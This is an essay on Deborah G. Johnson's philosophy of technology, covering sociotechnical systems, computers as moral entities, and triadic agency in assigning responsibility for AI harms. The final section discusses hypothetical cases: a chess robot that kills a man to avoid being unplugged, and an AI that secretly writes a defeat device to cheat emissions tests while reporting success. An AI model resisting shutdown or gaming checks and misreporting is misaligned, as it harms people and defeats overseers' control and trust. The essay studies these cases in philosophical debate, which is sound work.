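# Deborah G. Johnson's view of technologies as sociotechnical systems

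## What does Johnson mean by a sociotechnical system?

Deborah G. Johnson, an American philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, holds that every technology is a sociotechnical system, made up of artifacts together with the people, practices, institutions and knowledge that make them work and give them meaning. An artifact is a human-made object taken by itself, such as a device or a program, and is only part of a technology. Johnson, born in 1945, published the textbook *Computer Ethics* in 1985, when the subject hardly existed, and later chaired the Department of Science, Technology and Society in the University of Virginia's engineering school. She took the idea of sociotechnical systems, which is behind most of her later work, from the department's field, science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another.

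In *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, the opening chapter of her textbook's fourth edition, Johnson describes a series of American television commercials that showed a crowd of technicians and operators following a phone company's customers around. She thinks the joke is more or less literally right, because the phone consists of both the handset and these workers. If so, an ethicist who looks only at the handset, or only at the person holding it, misses most of the subject.

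### The artifact as an abstraction

In ordinary speech "technology" means devices, but Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, uses the word for the whole sociotechnical system and calls the material object an "artifact." She writes that "artifacts are abstractions from reality," although most people would suppose that the object is concrete and its social surroundings are vague. People always encounter a particular computer in a particular place, with particular users, inside some institution and for some purpose. To arrive at the artifact, a person has to remove all of this in thought. Johnson allows this, but she worries that people do it without noticing and then mistake the artifact for the whole technology.

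The vocabulary comes from STS. Wiebe Bijker wrote of sociotechnical ensembles, the historian Thomas Hughes of sociotechnical systems, and John Law, in a study of Portuguese expansion, of networks. Johnson doesn't go into the differences between their theories. She cites them because they agree that the social and the technical should be studied in combination.

Johnson's case for seeing technologies as sociotechnical systems rests partly on their origins. Computers would not exist without bodies of knowledge, manufacturing plants, mines and training. That alone does not show much, since something can be needed to make a thing without being part of it. But in the textbook Johnson also claims that an artifact can function only as part of a social system. Her example is software for monitoring employees at their computers, which monitors no one until people have done much more than write the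 code. The company selling it must secure legal ownership, write documentation, and market and distribute the product. The customer must then train supervisors, fit the software to the kind of work the employees do, learn to interpret the output, and perhaps write a new policy and obtain the workers' consent.

Johnson also argues that someone who has never heard of chess can describe a rook's shape, size and material without knowing what a rook is, because its meaning depends on the rules, the goal and the other pieces. Similarly, she says, someone can describe the code of a word processor or a data-mining tool without knowing what the tool is.

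The claim about function is easier to challenge than the claim about meaning. A landmine can keep working for decades after the army that laid it has disbanded, with no trained user nearby. Johnson could accept this, since she says in the 2006 paper that artifacts behave from necessity once people have created and deployed them. But she cannot then hold that an artifact does nothing unless social practices surround it at that moment, and the textbook comes close to that claim ("The mere existence of an artifact doesn't do anything"). The example doesn't undermine the claim about meaning, because nobody could learn from a description of the casing and the charge what a landmine is for, or who did wrong in laying it.

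In a 1997 paper, Johnson asked whether the global information infrastructure was a democratic technology, and answered by identifying the values in the Internet, which she sorted into metaphysical, moral, material and associational. Ten years later, in *Democracy, Technology, and Information Societies*, Johnson (2007) returned to the question, this time treating the Internet as a sociotechnical system. She included in it the hardware, software and telecommunication links, the companies that make and sell them, the agencies that press people to go online, the users who have to learn how, and regulatory bodies such as ICANN, which helps keep the network running. She also treated democracy as a sociotechnical system, made up of social institutions and artifacts such as buildings, voting machines, maps and web sites.

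Johnson says little in the paper about what she had given up, and she still writes that technology "embodies" values. But she had previously asked which values the Internet carries, and she now asks who makes the decisions that shape it, through which institutions, and whether the people affected have any say. This is a better question for a political philosopher because someone can act on the answer.

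### Three corrections

The 2007 paper draws from STS a list of three common mistakes about technology. Johnson builds her method on the same list in the fourth edition of *Computer Ethics*, written around the same time with contributions from the computer scientist Keith W. Miller. There she criticizes what she calls the standard account of computer ethics, which goes back to a 1985 article by the philosopher James Moor. Moor held that computers create new possibilities for action before there are policies to cover them, and that the ethicist's job is to fill this "policy vacuum", often after clearing up a conceptual confusion. For instance, when hackers first copied files from other people's mainframes, it was unclear whether they had stolen anything, because the files were still there.

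Johnson thinks Moor's account, though not wrong, fits any new technology, from organ transplants to workplace drug tests, and so doesn't identify anything particular to computers. She also thinks it focuses on the moment a technology arrives. Technology then looks like something that appears finished and has an impact, and ethicists overlook both the design stage before it arrives and the long period afterwards when it is simply part of how people live. The three corrections are meant to fix this, and she applies all of them to Facebook.

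The first mistake is technological determinism, which Johnson breaks into two claims: that technology develops independently of society, and that once a society adopts a technology, the technology determines what that society is like. The historian Lynn White's thesis that feudalism came from the stirrup is the famous case. The belief that the Internet will sooner or later bring democracy to any country that adopts it is a more recent one. Johnson rejects the claim of independent development outright. Funding decisions, wars, markets, laws and cultural taste all steer what engineers make, although nature limits what they can make. The claim about determining society she only weakens, because technology plainly does shape how people live. In place of determinism she puts co-shaping, the thesis that society shapes technology while technology shapes society. (Her later papers call this co-production.)

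Mark Zuckerberg was a student at Harvard when he designed Facebook to fit the way students already dealt with one another, so the site did not follow from some inner logic of computing. It then changed how students dealt with one another, since they could now keep up with people at any distance and at any hour. Users also changed the site. When the company made adding a friend send an alert to all of a user's other friends, users complained until the feature became optional. The thesis is only that influence runs both ways, not that a certain amount runs in each direction in a given case. Its value is partly practical. In the 2007 paper, Johnson calls determinism something like a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who think a technology could not have been otherwise do not look for those who chose it.

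Johnson treats technologies as sociotechnical systems, although people habitually equate technology with material objects. She remarks that Facebook users already think of the site as a social network, but they were surprised by how many people the network included. Programmers write and maintain the code under the direction of administrators, who answer to advertisers, investors and others as well as users. Recruiters and police officers were also reading users' pages.

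The remaining mistake is to think that technology is neutral. Johnson's example is Beacon, a Facebook feature that told a member's friends whenever the member bought something online. One man had planned to surprise his wife with a ring, but everyone in his network heard about it before he could give it to her. Facebook's interest in revenue conflicted with its users' interest in choosing what their friends saw, and Beacon favoured the company until protests led Facebook to dismantle it. Johnson concludes that changes in the site's architecture change "the values embedded in the system", a phrase she later gave up.

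Johnson also applies the systems view to a better-known case. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that Robert Moses, the New York planner, built the bridges over Long Island's roads too low for buses, and so kept poor and mostly Black city residents from the beaches. Other writers have disputed what Moses intended. Johnson says the exclusion resulted from the height of the bridges combined with the size of the buses, the distance to the beach, poor people's lack of cars, and a habit of sorting people by race, rather than from the bridges alone. A change in any one of these might have changed the result.

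Johnson uses an invented case to show how seeing technologies as sociotechnical systems can help someone make a decision. Kathy Pascal is the guardian of her mother, Ada, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Ada's nursing home proposes to put a radio-frequency tag the size of a grain of rice under her skin, so that sensors can locate her if she wanders and staff can double-check her records when they give her medicine. Kathy fears that the tag is demeaning. Whether it is depends on how the staff treat Ada during the implantation, what they do with the data, and whether they visit her less once a screen shows where she is, so Kathy can't settle the question by studying the chip alone. She can ask about these practices, and the home can change them by retraining staff or altering the procedure, without changing the chip.

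This is the textbook's best argument for the approach, which replaces a question nobody could answer with several that can be answered. Johnson admits that the approach raises more questions than Kathy would otherwise have thought to ask, and that no analyst can fully separate the social and technical parts of the situation.

### *Technology and Society*

Johnson took the same idea to a wider audience in *Technology and Society* (Johnson and Wetmore, 2009), an anthology of 34 readings. She edited it with Jameson Wetmore of Arizona State University, who had worked with her as a postdoctoral researcher in Virginia (University of Virginia, 2008). Its five parts cover visions of the future, theories of how technology and society interact, values, the complexity of sociotechnical systems, and the challenges of the twenty-first century. In the introduction, Johnson and Wetmore ask how technology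 constitutes the world, what kind of future is desirable, and how people can steer technology towards it.

The theoretical readings supply much of what Johnson's own short statements leave out. Trevor Pinch and Bijker use the history of the bicycle to develop "interpretive flexibility", the idea that different groups can understand the same artifact differently. Hughes argues that large systems tend to become harder to redirect as they grow, which he calls technological momentum. This explains why determinism can seem true of old systems but not young ones. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argues that nonhuman things play a part in social networks alongside people. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig treats computer code as a form of regulation, like law, markets and social norms.

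Other readings are case studies, and several are about people whom a design leaves out. Richard Dyer traces how photography and film technology served darker-skinned people badly. Rachel Weber shows that the designers of military cockpits took the male body as their norm. Wetmore's own chapter is about Amish communities, whose values have led them to arrange their technologies quite differently from their American neighbours. This is useful evidence for co-shaping, because people with access to much the same artifacts ended up with different technologies in Johnson's sense. The readings also include a work of fiction, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), which imagines a bleak future that technology has transformed.

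The editors, Johnson and Wetmore, argue that technology is a combination of things and people, and that such combinations both affect values and respond to them. They conclude that those who contribute to a sociotechnical system are not merely making a thing: "they are building society and making value decisions that will affect society." The conclusion follows, but it covers a very broad group. The introduction counts venture capitalists, executives, engineers, marketers, regulators, campaigners and every individual who decides whether and how to use a device. If all of them are building society, the conclusion does not yet show what responsibilities an engineer has that a shopper does not.

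Two reviewers liked the book's range, and neither questioned the concept of a sociotechnical system. One called the book very well assembled and thought it would provoke argument in a seminar or among friends, but was surprised to find nothing on the technology behind open-access publishing. The other regretted the absence of pragmatist philosophy, particularly John Dewey, who had long before rejected the idea that science flows one way into society. This reviewer also noticed that the collection hardly mentions policy by name, despite its concern with decisions about the future.

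The second edition, which Massive Bookshop's listing of *Technology and Society, second edition* dates to 24 August 2021, is nearly a new book. According to the description on The Living Library, it has twenty-one new essays and fifteen from the first edition, so more than half of the original readings were dropped. Latour and Francis Fukuyama are still among the authors, and the Bengali writer Rokeya Sakhawat Hossain has been added. The description on Random House's page for *Technology and Society, second edition* says the book's treatment of race and gender fills a gap in earlier theorizing, and lists cybersecurity, geoengineering and the myth of neutral technology among the topics. The first edition also addressed race and gender, as Dyer's and Weber's chapters show, but they are a theme of many more readings in the second.

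### What the view asks of engineers

*STS and Ethics* (Johnson and Wetmore 2008), a chapter in the standard handbook of the STS field, drew out implications for engineering ethics. Johnson's 2007 paper cites the chapter for its two-part analysis of determinism. On that analysis, an engineer who believes that technology follows its own course is responsible only for competent work, while one who accepts co-shaping has to recognize that the design could have been different and that her choices helped shape it.

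In the 2007 paper, Johnson explains what her view requires of computing professionals. She starts from the democratic idea that individuals should have a say in decisions that affect their lives, which she grounds in Kant's view of persons as ends in themselves. For her, choices about technology are choices about what kind of society to have. Yet most citizens and most public officials cannot fully understand the systems they depend on, so they have to trust the experts. This makes the experts "invisible social designers and even legislators", whether or not they think of themselves that way. Johnson wants universities to train them as "sociotechnical analysts", Benjamin Cohen's term, who give social, political and economic questions as much weight as mathematics and physics.

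Citizens also need enough education to take part in meaningful discussion of technological choices. Johnson thinks the market already gives them a say, but only over certain kinds of products. She calls educating citizens the hard part and admits she has no answer for how to do it.

The systems view might give engineers a way to avoid responsibility. If outcomes come from a whole network of people and things, each person in the network can blame the rest. Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, lists the old ways of avoiding responsibility, such as blaming the gods, fate or the system, and observes that "technology" or "the organization" works quite well as an excuse for engineers. Johnson plainly intends her view to make engineers take responsibility, but the idea of a sociotechnical system does not by itself rule the excuse out. She needs a further account of who is responsible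 for what.

### Where does a system end?

The Long Island bridges also show how hard it is to decide what to leave out of a sociotechnical system. If the system includes bus sizes, car ownership and ideas about race, it could also include the labour market that made some people poor and the tax system that paid for the roads. An analyst who has to include everything connected with an artifact will never finish, and two analysts who stop at different places may reach different conclusions about what looks like the same technology.

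Kroes, Franssen and colleagues, in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, note that deciding what belongs to a system has long been a problem in systems engineering. They propose including anything that is necessary for the system's intended function and that someone could design. For civil aviation, they say, this includes human agents and social institutions as well as aircraft. The rule gives a usable boundary, but it would not suit Johnson. It would leave out a society's habit of sorting people by race, which made the low bridges an injustice, because nobody designs that habit and it is not part of a bridge's purpose.

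Johnson counts more technologies as sociotechnical systems than Franssen and Kroes do. In *Sociotechnical Systems*, Franssen and Kroes take the prototypical artifact to be a single object that one person uses for one purpose. They set apart a class of constructs with no single user, typically infrastructures such as air transport and the electricity network. Johnson makes no such distinction and applies the term even to toasters and playpens. The two usages agree about a power grid, but hers is more demanding for a toaster and is useful there only when the toaster's surroundings make some difference to the question at hand.

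In a later paper, *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (2024), Johnson and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo concede that it is nearly impossible to analyse the whole of a sociotechnical system. Analysts therefore pick out the aspects they need. Some concentrate on users, others on power relations, historical change, regulation, funding or values.

This accurately describes what scholars do, and no field studies its objects whole. But it gives no way to tell when a selection has left out something necessary, which was the complaint against people who look only at the artifact. Johnson comes closer to a criterion in the 2006 paper, where she argues that some levels of abstraction are irrelevant to whether computers are moral agents (she denies that they are). These are the levels that separate a machine's behaviour from the practices it belongs to and from the people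 who design and use it. She made this restriction only for that debate. If it were applied to other debates, an analyst could study how a company paid for its monitoring software and ignore how supervisors read the output, or the reverse, but could not judge what the system does to workers from the code alone.

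## Why does Johnson call computers moral entities but not moral agents?

In her 2006 paper, Johnson argues that computers are moral entities, her term for things that are part of moral action and open to moral evaluation without being moral agents. A moral agent can act on its own intentions and bear responsibility for what it does. Philosophers were then arguing about whether computers are, or could become, moral agents, and Johnson thought both sides wrongly assumed that computers must either be moral agents or lie outside morality altogether.

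Johnson denies that computers are moral agents on the basis of an idea about human freedom. She argues that they are still moral entities because people design them. The second argument is much better.

### Five conditions for an action

Johnson takes her test from what she calls the traditional account of moral agency, which ties responsibility to voluntary, intended behaviour. A sneeze has causes, but nobody sneezes for a reason. Someone who fires a gun, by contrast, can usually cite beliefs and desires that explain why. Drawing on contemporary action theory, and on joint work with the philosopher Thomas Powers, she gives five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as action:

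1. The agent has an internal mental state, made up of beliefs, desires and the like, which includes an intending to act.
2. An outward event occurs: the agent moves or does something.
3. The internal state causes that event.
4. The event has an effect on the world outside the agent.
5. The effect falls on a patient, a being that others can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers easily meet conditions 2 to 5. Changes inside a computer cause outward events, such as new pixels on a screen, a sound or a movement in another machine, and these can help or hurt people. One of her examples is a signal that turns off a life-support machine. Johnson doesn't deny that computers have internal states on the grounds that all their states are physical, because brain states are physical too and raise the same difficulty for humans.

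This leaves condition 1. Most writers had argued about whether a computer's internal states could be mental states. Johnson thinks they could count as mental only in a stretched sense of the word, but she puts more weight on the intending to act, the mental state that arises from freedom and turns beliefs and desires into action. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires. Both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her and see a gun at hand. John picks up the gun, aims it at Mary and pulls the trigger, while Jack does nothing. Only John formed an intending to act, and Johnson traces this difference to their freedom.

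Johnson stipulates that the two men in her example share their beliefs and desires, but not that they are alike in every other way. Jack may be more timid than John, or in the habit of leaving such things to the police, and either trait could have caused him not to form the intention. So the example supports the view that intending is more than believing and desiring, but it gives no reason to accept her further claim that intending is free of prior causes. Johnson concedes that this part of human behaviour is "somewhat mysterious", and accepts it because she thinks morality and accountability would be incoherent without it.

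Some defenders of computer agency accept the requirement and argue that computers can meet it. They point out that neural networks learn to behave in ways their programmers cannot follow, and suggest that these systems may also be non-deterministic. Johnson replies that a computer might be free in some sense without being free in the way humans are. Humans and computers have different kinds of bodies, and "we have no way of knowing" whether their kinds of indeterminism are alike in the way that matters morally.

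### Why a landmine is not neutral

Philosophers in the tradition of Descartes group machines with natural objects because both behave mechanically. Johnson thinks this is why moral philosophers paid so little attention to artifacts. She responds that artifacts have intentionality. She means that their designers made them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, not that they have mental states.

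Johnson compares an artifact to a mathematical function, which turns an input into an output. When someone types words into a search engine, the results depend on the words and on the design, even though the designers did not specify every result in advance. A stick also behaves predictably when someone swings it at a rock, but nobody designed the stick, and it could not have been otherwise. Somebody decided how the search engine would respond and could have decided differently, so people can sensibly ask whether the decision was good.

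"Intentionality" is perhaps a poor word for this. Johnson says that it brings computers "closer to moral agents than is generally recognized", but by her definition it would bring toasters closer too. She needs only the claim that an artifact's behaviour results from people's choices, which is hard to deny.

Johnson's main example is a landmine. Soldiers bury it during a battle, and many years later a child steps on it and dies. The mine explodes under any weight above a certain level, without a human operator. The designer and the soldiers did not mean to kill this child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in that field and why it went off. Johnson therefore thinks it is a mistake to call the mine autonomous, or to say that it exploded from necessity, as a rock falls, because both descriptions ignore the explosion's connection to what people did.

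The designer gave the mine its power to kill, the soldiers started the action by placing it, and the mine exploded. Johnson says that moral analysis can focus on the designer, the user or the artifact. An ethicist can ask whether the soldiers should have mined a field where children might later play, and also whether a mine should explode under a child's weight or stay live for decades after a war. The last two questions are about the artifact, and they make sense even though nobody thinks the mine is guilty of anything.

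Johnson then considers a harder case, in which someone releases a harmful program on the Internet and the program improves with experience. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She thinks this changes nothing, because even when the program learns, "it learns as it was programmed to learn." The designer, program and user still act together, and the two people have taken a risk by releasing something they do not fully understand.

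She is right that the learning does not remove these people from the action. Whether it affects their blame is less clear. Earlier in the same paper Johnson says that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee, and she describes the program's consequences as ones its designer and user cannot foresee. Her remark about risk suggests a way out: they are to blame for running the risk, whatever then happens. But this needs an account of which risks are acceptable, and the 2006 paper does not give one. (Johnson later developed the triad into a theory of responsibility, which she called triadic agency.)

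### Choosing a level of abstraction

The rival view she had most in mind came from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, then at Oxford. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) argues that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which an observer describes it, meaning the features the observer chooses to record. At a given level, a thing is an agent if it is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). It is a moral agent if it can also do things that cause moral good or evil. It does not need free will, mental states or responsibility.

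They illustrate the role of levels with a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Its operator adds beads for moves that led to a win or a draw and removes beads for moves that led to a loss. Someone who only watches a long series of games sees a player that improves, so the machine is an agent at that level. It is not an agent at the level of someone who can also see the beads and read the operating rules, because that person finds only a fixed procedure.

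Johnson describes the learning program at a level that shows its inner workings, and Floridi and Sanders could agree that nothing described at that level is an agent. They and Johnson disagree about which level suits a moral question. Johnson applies her sociotechnical premise here, arguing that a description that leaves out a machine's makers and users cannot show that the machine is a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders imagine two carers in a hospital, one human and one artificial. One kills a patient and the other cures her. An observer who records only how the two interact, change and learn cannot tell which is the human, and Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents. On Johnson's view, the observer cannot tell because he has chosen to ignore who built the artificial carer and who put it on the ward.

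That complaint is fair, but the sociotechnical premise shows only that computers never act alone. A human surgeon also relies on other people, her training, her instruments and the hospital's rules, and Johnson herself insists that people could not act as they do without artifacts. If this kind of dependence ruled out moral agency, the surgeon would not be a moral agent either. Johnson thinks the surgeon is a moral agent because the surgeon is free, so the argument that computers are not moral agents also depends on the claim about freedom.

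Floridi and Sanders answer the worry that nobody can sensibly blame a program by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable if it is the source of some good or evil, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is a source of good, although for the dog it is a game. When software does harm, Floridi and Sanders want people to modify, disconnect or delete it without first looking for someone to blame among the programmers, managers and suppliers who produced it.

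This is sensible advice, but people can delete a program without thinking of it as a moral agent. An agent that is accountable but never responsible also looks much like Johnson's moral entity. The practical difference concerns what people do after something goes wrong. Floridi and Sanders count it an advantage that people can stop searching for a responsible individual, while Johnson fears that people will stop searching.

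Johnson and Miller (2008) replied to Floridi and Sanders in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, using Pinch and Bijker's idea of interpretive flexibility to argue that the meaning of "artificial agent" is still unsettled. Johnson and Miller think people have to decide how to understand computers that behave independently, since there is no hidden fact about whether such systems are really moral agents. They argue that people should decide in a way that keeps the computers tied to human beings.

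They also warned against inferring too much from a machine's performance. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* summarises their argument. A scientific model has to match the part of the world it represents, whereas an operational model only has to produce a result. Tollon gives the example of a trading program, which can make money without modelling how any human trader thinks. So a machine's doing a person's job is no evidence that it does what the person does. For example, a traffic light and a police officer can both direct traffic without being morally the same.

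This argument works against anyone who infers agency from success at a task. It is less effective against Floridi and Sanders, who never claimed that programs think as people do and say it doesn't matter whether they do. The appeal to interpretive flexibility also fits badly with the 2006 paper. If people have yet to decide what artificial agents are, then Johnson's claim that computers are not moral agents looks like a recommendation rather than the discovery of a permanent fact.

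### Powers's change of mind

Johnson worked out the five conditions with Powers, who later used much the same account of action to reach the opposite conclusion. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) agrees with her that a moral agent must act for its own reasons, and that every artifact carries the intentions of its designers. He calls this external intentionality and compares it to the meaning of a written sentence or a map. But he thinks some computers could also have internal intentional states, such as beliefs and plans of their own, which cause what they do.

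He starts from the claim that human beings are entirely material ("there is no ghost; we are all machine"). If evolution could produce creatures that act for reasons out of nothing but matter, then a computer could in principle have everything that acting for reasons requires. The fact that nobody can find a reason among the circuits doesn't rule this out, since nobody can find one in a brain scan either. A neuroscientist might use a scan to explain a man's odd behaviour, but the man could not learn from it what his reasons were.

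Powers also objects to insisting on inspecting a computer's inner states before granting it agency. He argues that no human being could meet this standard, because nobody has direct access to another person's reasons and people infer them from speech and conduct. He does not direct this objection at Johnson's remark that we have "no way of knowing" about machine freedom, but it applies to her. She could answer that people have bodies and brains of the same kind, which gives each of them some reason to generalise from their own case. This is a good reason to be less sure about computers than about other people, but it doesn't justify being sure that computers are not free.

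His positive case is weaker. Powers holds that a computer could have internal intentional states without being conscious, and his proof is that a book has meaningful content but is not conscious. But by his own distinction a book has only external intentionality, so it cannot show that the internal kind is possible without consciousness. He also cites Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who said that a chess program represents the pieces on the board and intends to beat its opponent. Johnson would say that designers made the program to choose winning moves, and nothing in the example contradicts her.

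Powers raises the objection that a computer "couldn't have done otherwise." He responds by asking whether the states that caused its behaviour were its own, not whether it was free to form them. This is his deepest disagreement with Johnson, who thinks an agent must be free in some further sense.

### From "no way of knowing" to "never"

Tollon calls Johnson's view instrumentalist because she holds that people set the targets and machines only carry them out. The label is fair in that respect, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that machines are neutral tools, since Johnson devotes half of her paper to arguing that they are not. Tollon also reads her as denying that a hammer has intentionality, but people design hammers too, and nothing in her account rules out intentionality in a hammer.

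Tollon's objection about free will is more serious. Johnson says that morality is coherent only because human behaviour is non-deterministic. This commits her to libertarianism about free will, the view that determinism would rule out free will and that human decisions are not determined. Many philosophers reject that view. Compatibilists think a person can be free even if earlier causes fix what she decides, for example because she acts on her own aims and nobody coerces her. Tollon objects that Johnson makes a question about machines depend on one of the hardest disputes in philosophy, when less demanding accounts of autonomy are available.

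If the compatibilists are right, Johnson's appeal to freedom no longer excludes computers, because a machine with aims of its own might be free in their sense. She would then have to rely on her claim that computers lack mental states. She defends that claim only briefly, by saying that a computer model of thought is not thought just because it models thought. A model of a storm is not a storm, but the dispute is over whether a good enough model of thinking would itself be thinking.

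Even if Johnson is right about free will, her conclusion doesn't follow. If nobody can know whether a computer's indeterminism resembles human freedom, then nobody is entitled to call a computer a moral agent. But that lack of knowledge doesn't establish her claim that computers "can never be" moral agents.

She may have meant a weaker claim. She writes that computers can never be "(autonomous, independent)" moral agents, and elsewhere that they are not moral agents "alone." On this reading, the reason is that people will always have made them, directly or indirectly, however independently they come to behave.

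But the fact that humans make computers does not settle whether computers are moral agents either. Parents produce children, and schools, laws and languages shape them, yet children grow up to be moral agents. Johnson could reply that parents do not design a child's responses. However, the designer of a learning program does not determine all of its responses either, and Johnson thinks that makes no difference. An action can also have more than one responsible agent. If a man trains and hires a killer, he is guilty, but the killer is still an agent. The human origin of computers does show that there are always people whose choices an ethicist can examine, whether or not the computer is an agent too.

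Other philosophers reach similar conclusions but make weaker claims. Brey (2014) calls artifacts "moral factors", an idea close to Johnson's moral entities, and says only that future robots will likely lack some of what full agency requires. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. This claim is about how particular systems work, so evidence could overturn it. It is already disputable for systems that pick up goals from training and from instructions in ordinary language.

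Johnson later became more careful. In *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency*, Johnson and Noorman (2014) distinguish three senses of agency: causing things to happen, acting on someone's behalf, and having autonomy. They accept that artifacts can be moral agents in the first sense and, metaphorically, in the second, as when a hospital machine keeps a patient breathing. They reserve moral autonomy for humans, arguing that it makes no sense to tell a being what it ought to do unless it can choose. But they admit that human autonomy still puzzles philosophers and that the status of humans and things is "not immutable."

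Johnson and Noorman's remaining reasons are mostly practical. Johnson's were partly practical in 2006 too, when she warned that treating computers as independent agents encourages technological determinism and discourages people from intervening. Johnson and Noorman point out that people call a clock that runs backwards broken, not irresponsible. They also argue that holding people responsible affects how they behave, so anyone who wants better artifacts should keep holding designers and users to account.

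This is a good argument, and it does not depend on Johnson's claim that computers will never be moral agents. In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) argue that a program's designer still has strong moral responsibility for it even if the program can modify all of the rules that control it and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Miller is also Johnson's co-author. If they are right, Johnson could have left open whether computers will ever be moral agents and still asked just as much of their designers.

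## Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm?

By 2017 much of the public talk about AI was about machines escaping human control. Johnson thought people who talked this way had lost sight of the designers and users she wanted to hold responsible. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Johnson and Verdicchio attribute fear of such machines partly to the word "autonomy", which AI researchers use in a technical sense but the public takes to mean the kind of autonomy humans have. They also blame sociotechnical blindness, their term for overlooking the people and institutions involved at every stage of an AI system.

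### What makes a program autonomous

Their main example is a program that buys shares in the best company available. Its designers have written the criteria for "best" into the code, but two companies may tie. The designers could make the program ask its user and wait for an answer, or they could have it break the tie without asking, by choosing the older company, the first in alphabetical order, or one at random. The second version seems more autonomous.

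Johnson and Verdicchio think that the absence of human intervention can't fully explain why a trading program is called autonomous. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no intervention either, and nobody would call it autonomous. Its programmer settled every step in advance, whereas the trading program's purchases depend on the market data it receives while running. They define an artifact as autonomous to the extent that conditions around it determine what it does while it operates, without a human stepping in. A garden sprinkler that measures soil moisture is therefore more autonomous than one on a timer, whose owner has to switch it off after rain.

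Autonomous artifacts are also harder to predict, since the point of using them is not having to watch them. But their hardware and code still limit what they can do. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may not know which way it will turn next but can be sure that it will not fly. Johnson and Verdicchio say the same of machines that learn. Microsoft's chatbot on Twitter picked up racial slurs from users, but it did not learn to get into bank accounts.

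The definition is good because it explains how engineers can call a vacuum cleaner autonomous without crediting it with free will. The point about limits is less reassuring than it sounds. An owner can learn a great deal from it about a machine that can only move and vacuum, but much less about a program that can write and run other programs, because that ability opens up most of what a computer can do.

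### Sociotechnical blindness

Johnson and Verdicchio treat AI systems as sociotechnical systems, which include people and institutions as well as programs and robots. An armed drone may select its own targets, but people decide when to launch it, and a strike counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one.

Johnson and Verdicchio accuse some AI researchers of forgetting the people who develop AI systems and decide where to use them. Steve Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot that kills a man who tries to unplug it, because nothing in its goal of playing chess counts against murder. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that someone would have had to give the robot sensors that could detect the man, a limb or weapon that could kill him, and software to control it, none of which it needs for chess. They argue that present AI will not develop into the machines in such stories unless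 people fund the research, connect programs to hardware and decide where to use them. Stories that leave out these decisions make the outcome seem to happen on its own.

This repeats the argument against technological determinism, and it is a fair complaint about how the stories are told. But it does not address Omohundro's worry that designers will give a machine a goal and some abilities without foreseeing what pursuing the goal will involve. That could happen even if people made every decision along the way. Knowing that a human chose the goal helps investigators decide whom to question afterwards, but it does not make the harm less likely.

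### The Volkswagen fraud

Johnson and Verdicchio's next paper is about software that had already done harm. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that used sensors to detect emissions tests. The software turned the emission controls on during tests and off during ordinary driving, when emissions could reach forty times the legal limit.

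The software, like an alarm clock, had what Johnson and Verdicchio call causal agency, because it made a difference to what happened. The people at Volkswagen also had intentional agency, the capacity to act on intentions, which Johnson and Verdicchio reserve for humans for much the same reasons Johnson gave in 2006. Neither idea describes the fraud adequately, because the first leaves out what anyone meant to do and the second leaves out the software, which made the fraud possible and helped shape what the engineers decided to do.

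They therefore introduce triadic agency, the combined agency of the user who sets a goal, the designer who pursues it and the artifact that helps achieve it. Volkswagen's top managers were the users, who wanted a car that would perform well and pass the test. "User" here means whoever commissions the artifact, not whoever drives the car. The engineers were the designers, and the defeat device was the artifact.

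According to the managers, the engineers added the software on their own after realizing that the engines would never pass without further investment. But the managers had set both goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure. An investigator who follows the triad must therefore consider the managers' intentions as well as the engineers', even if no manager ordered the fraud. The software is part of the agency behind the fraud but is not responsible for it.

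### When the designer is a machine

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to get the car through the test without raising costs. The AI reports success, but the agency later finds that the AI has written a new defeat device. The managers are still the users and the device is still the artifact, but the designer is now the AI.

They hold that the AI has only causal agency, so it cannot be malicious or negligent. To find out who was malicious or negligent, they go back to the earlier triad that produced the AI. In that triad, the managers were again the users, human software engineers were the designers, and their programming tools were the artifacts. The managers may have asked for an AI that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal. Or the engineers may have ignored an instruction to keep the AI within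 the law, or never asked whether it would work on tasks where the law mattered.

In their second extension, a superintelligence sets itself the goal of passing the test, devises the solution and carries it out, so it fills all three roles. Johnson and Verdicchio respond by tracing back through as many machines as necessary to a triad that includes humans. Those people may have been negligent in giving a machine goals without setting adequate limits on its behaviour. They admit that a long chain would make responsibility difficult, though not impossible, to attribute.

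They hold only humans responsible each time, for a practical reason Johnson had already given with Noorman. Responsibility is a way of motivating people, so it belongs with whoever can make bad outcomes less likely. Johnson made the same point more optimistically in a popular article for Reason, where she wrote that lawyers, insurers and the media make the creators of automated tools afraid of liability, and that this will keep robots in check.

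Johnson and Verdicchio need a practical reason because they cannot show that machines will never have intentions. They say that intentions are not computational, but admit they have no decisive evidence against the view that a computation could be a mental state. They add that the people who predict machines with intentions have no evidence either. If such a machine did exist, the humans whose actions led to it would still be responsible, but the argument does not show that only they would be.

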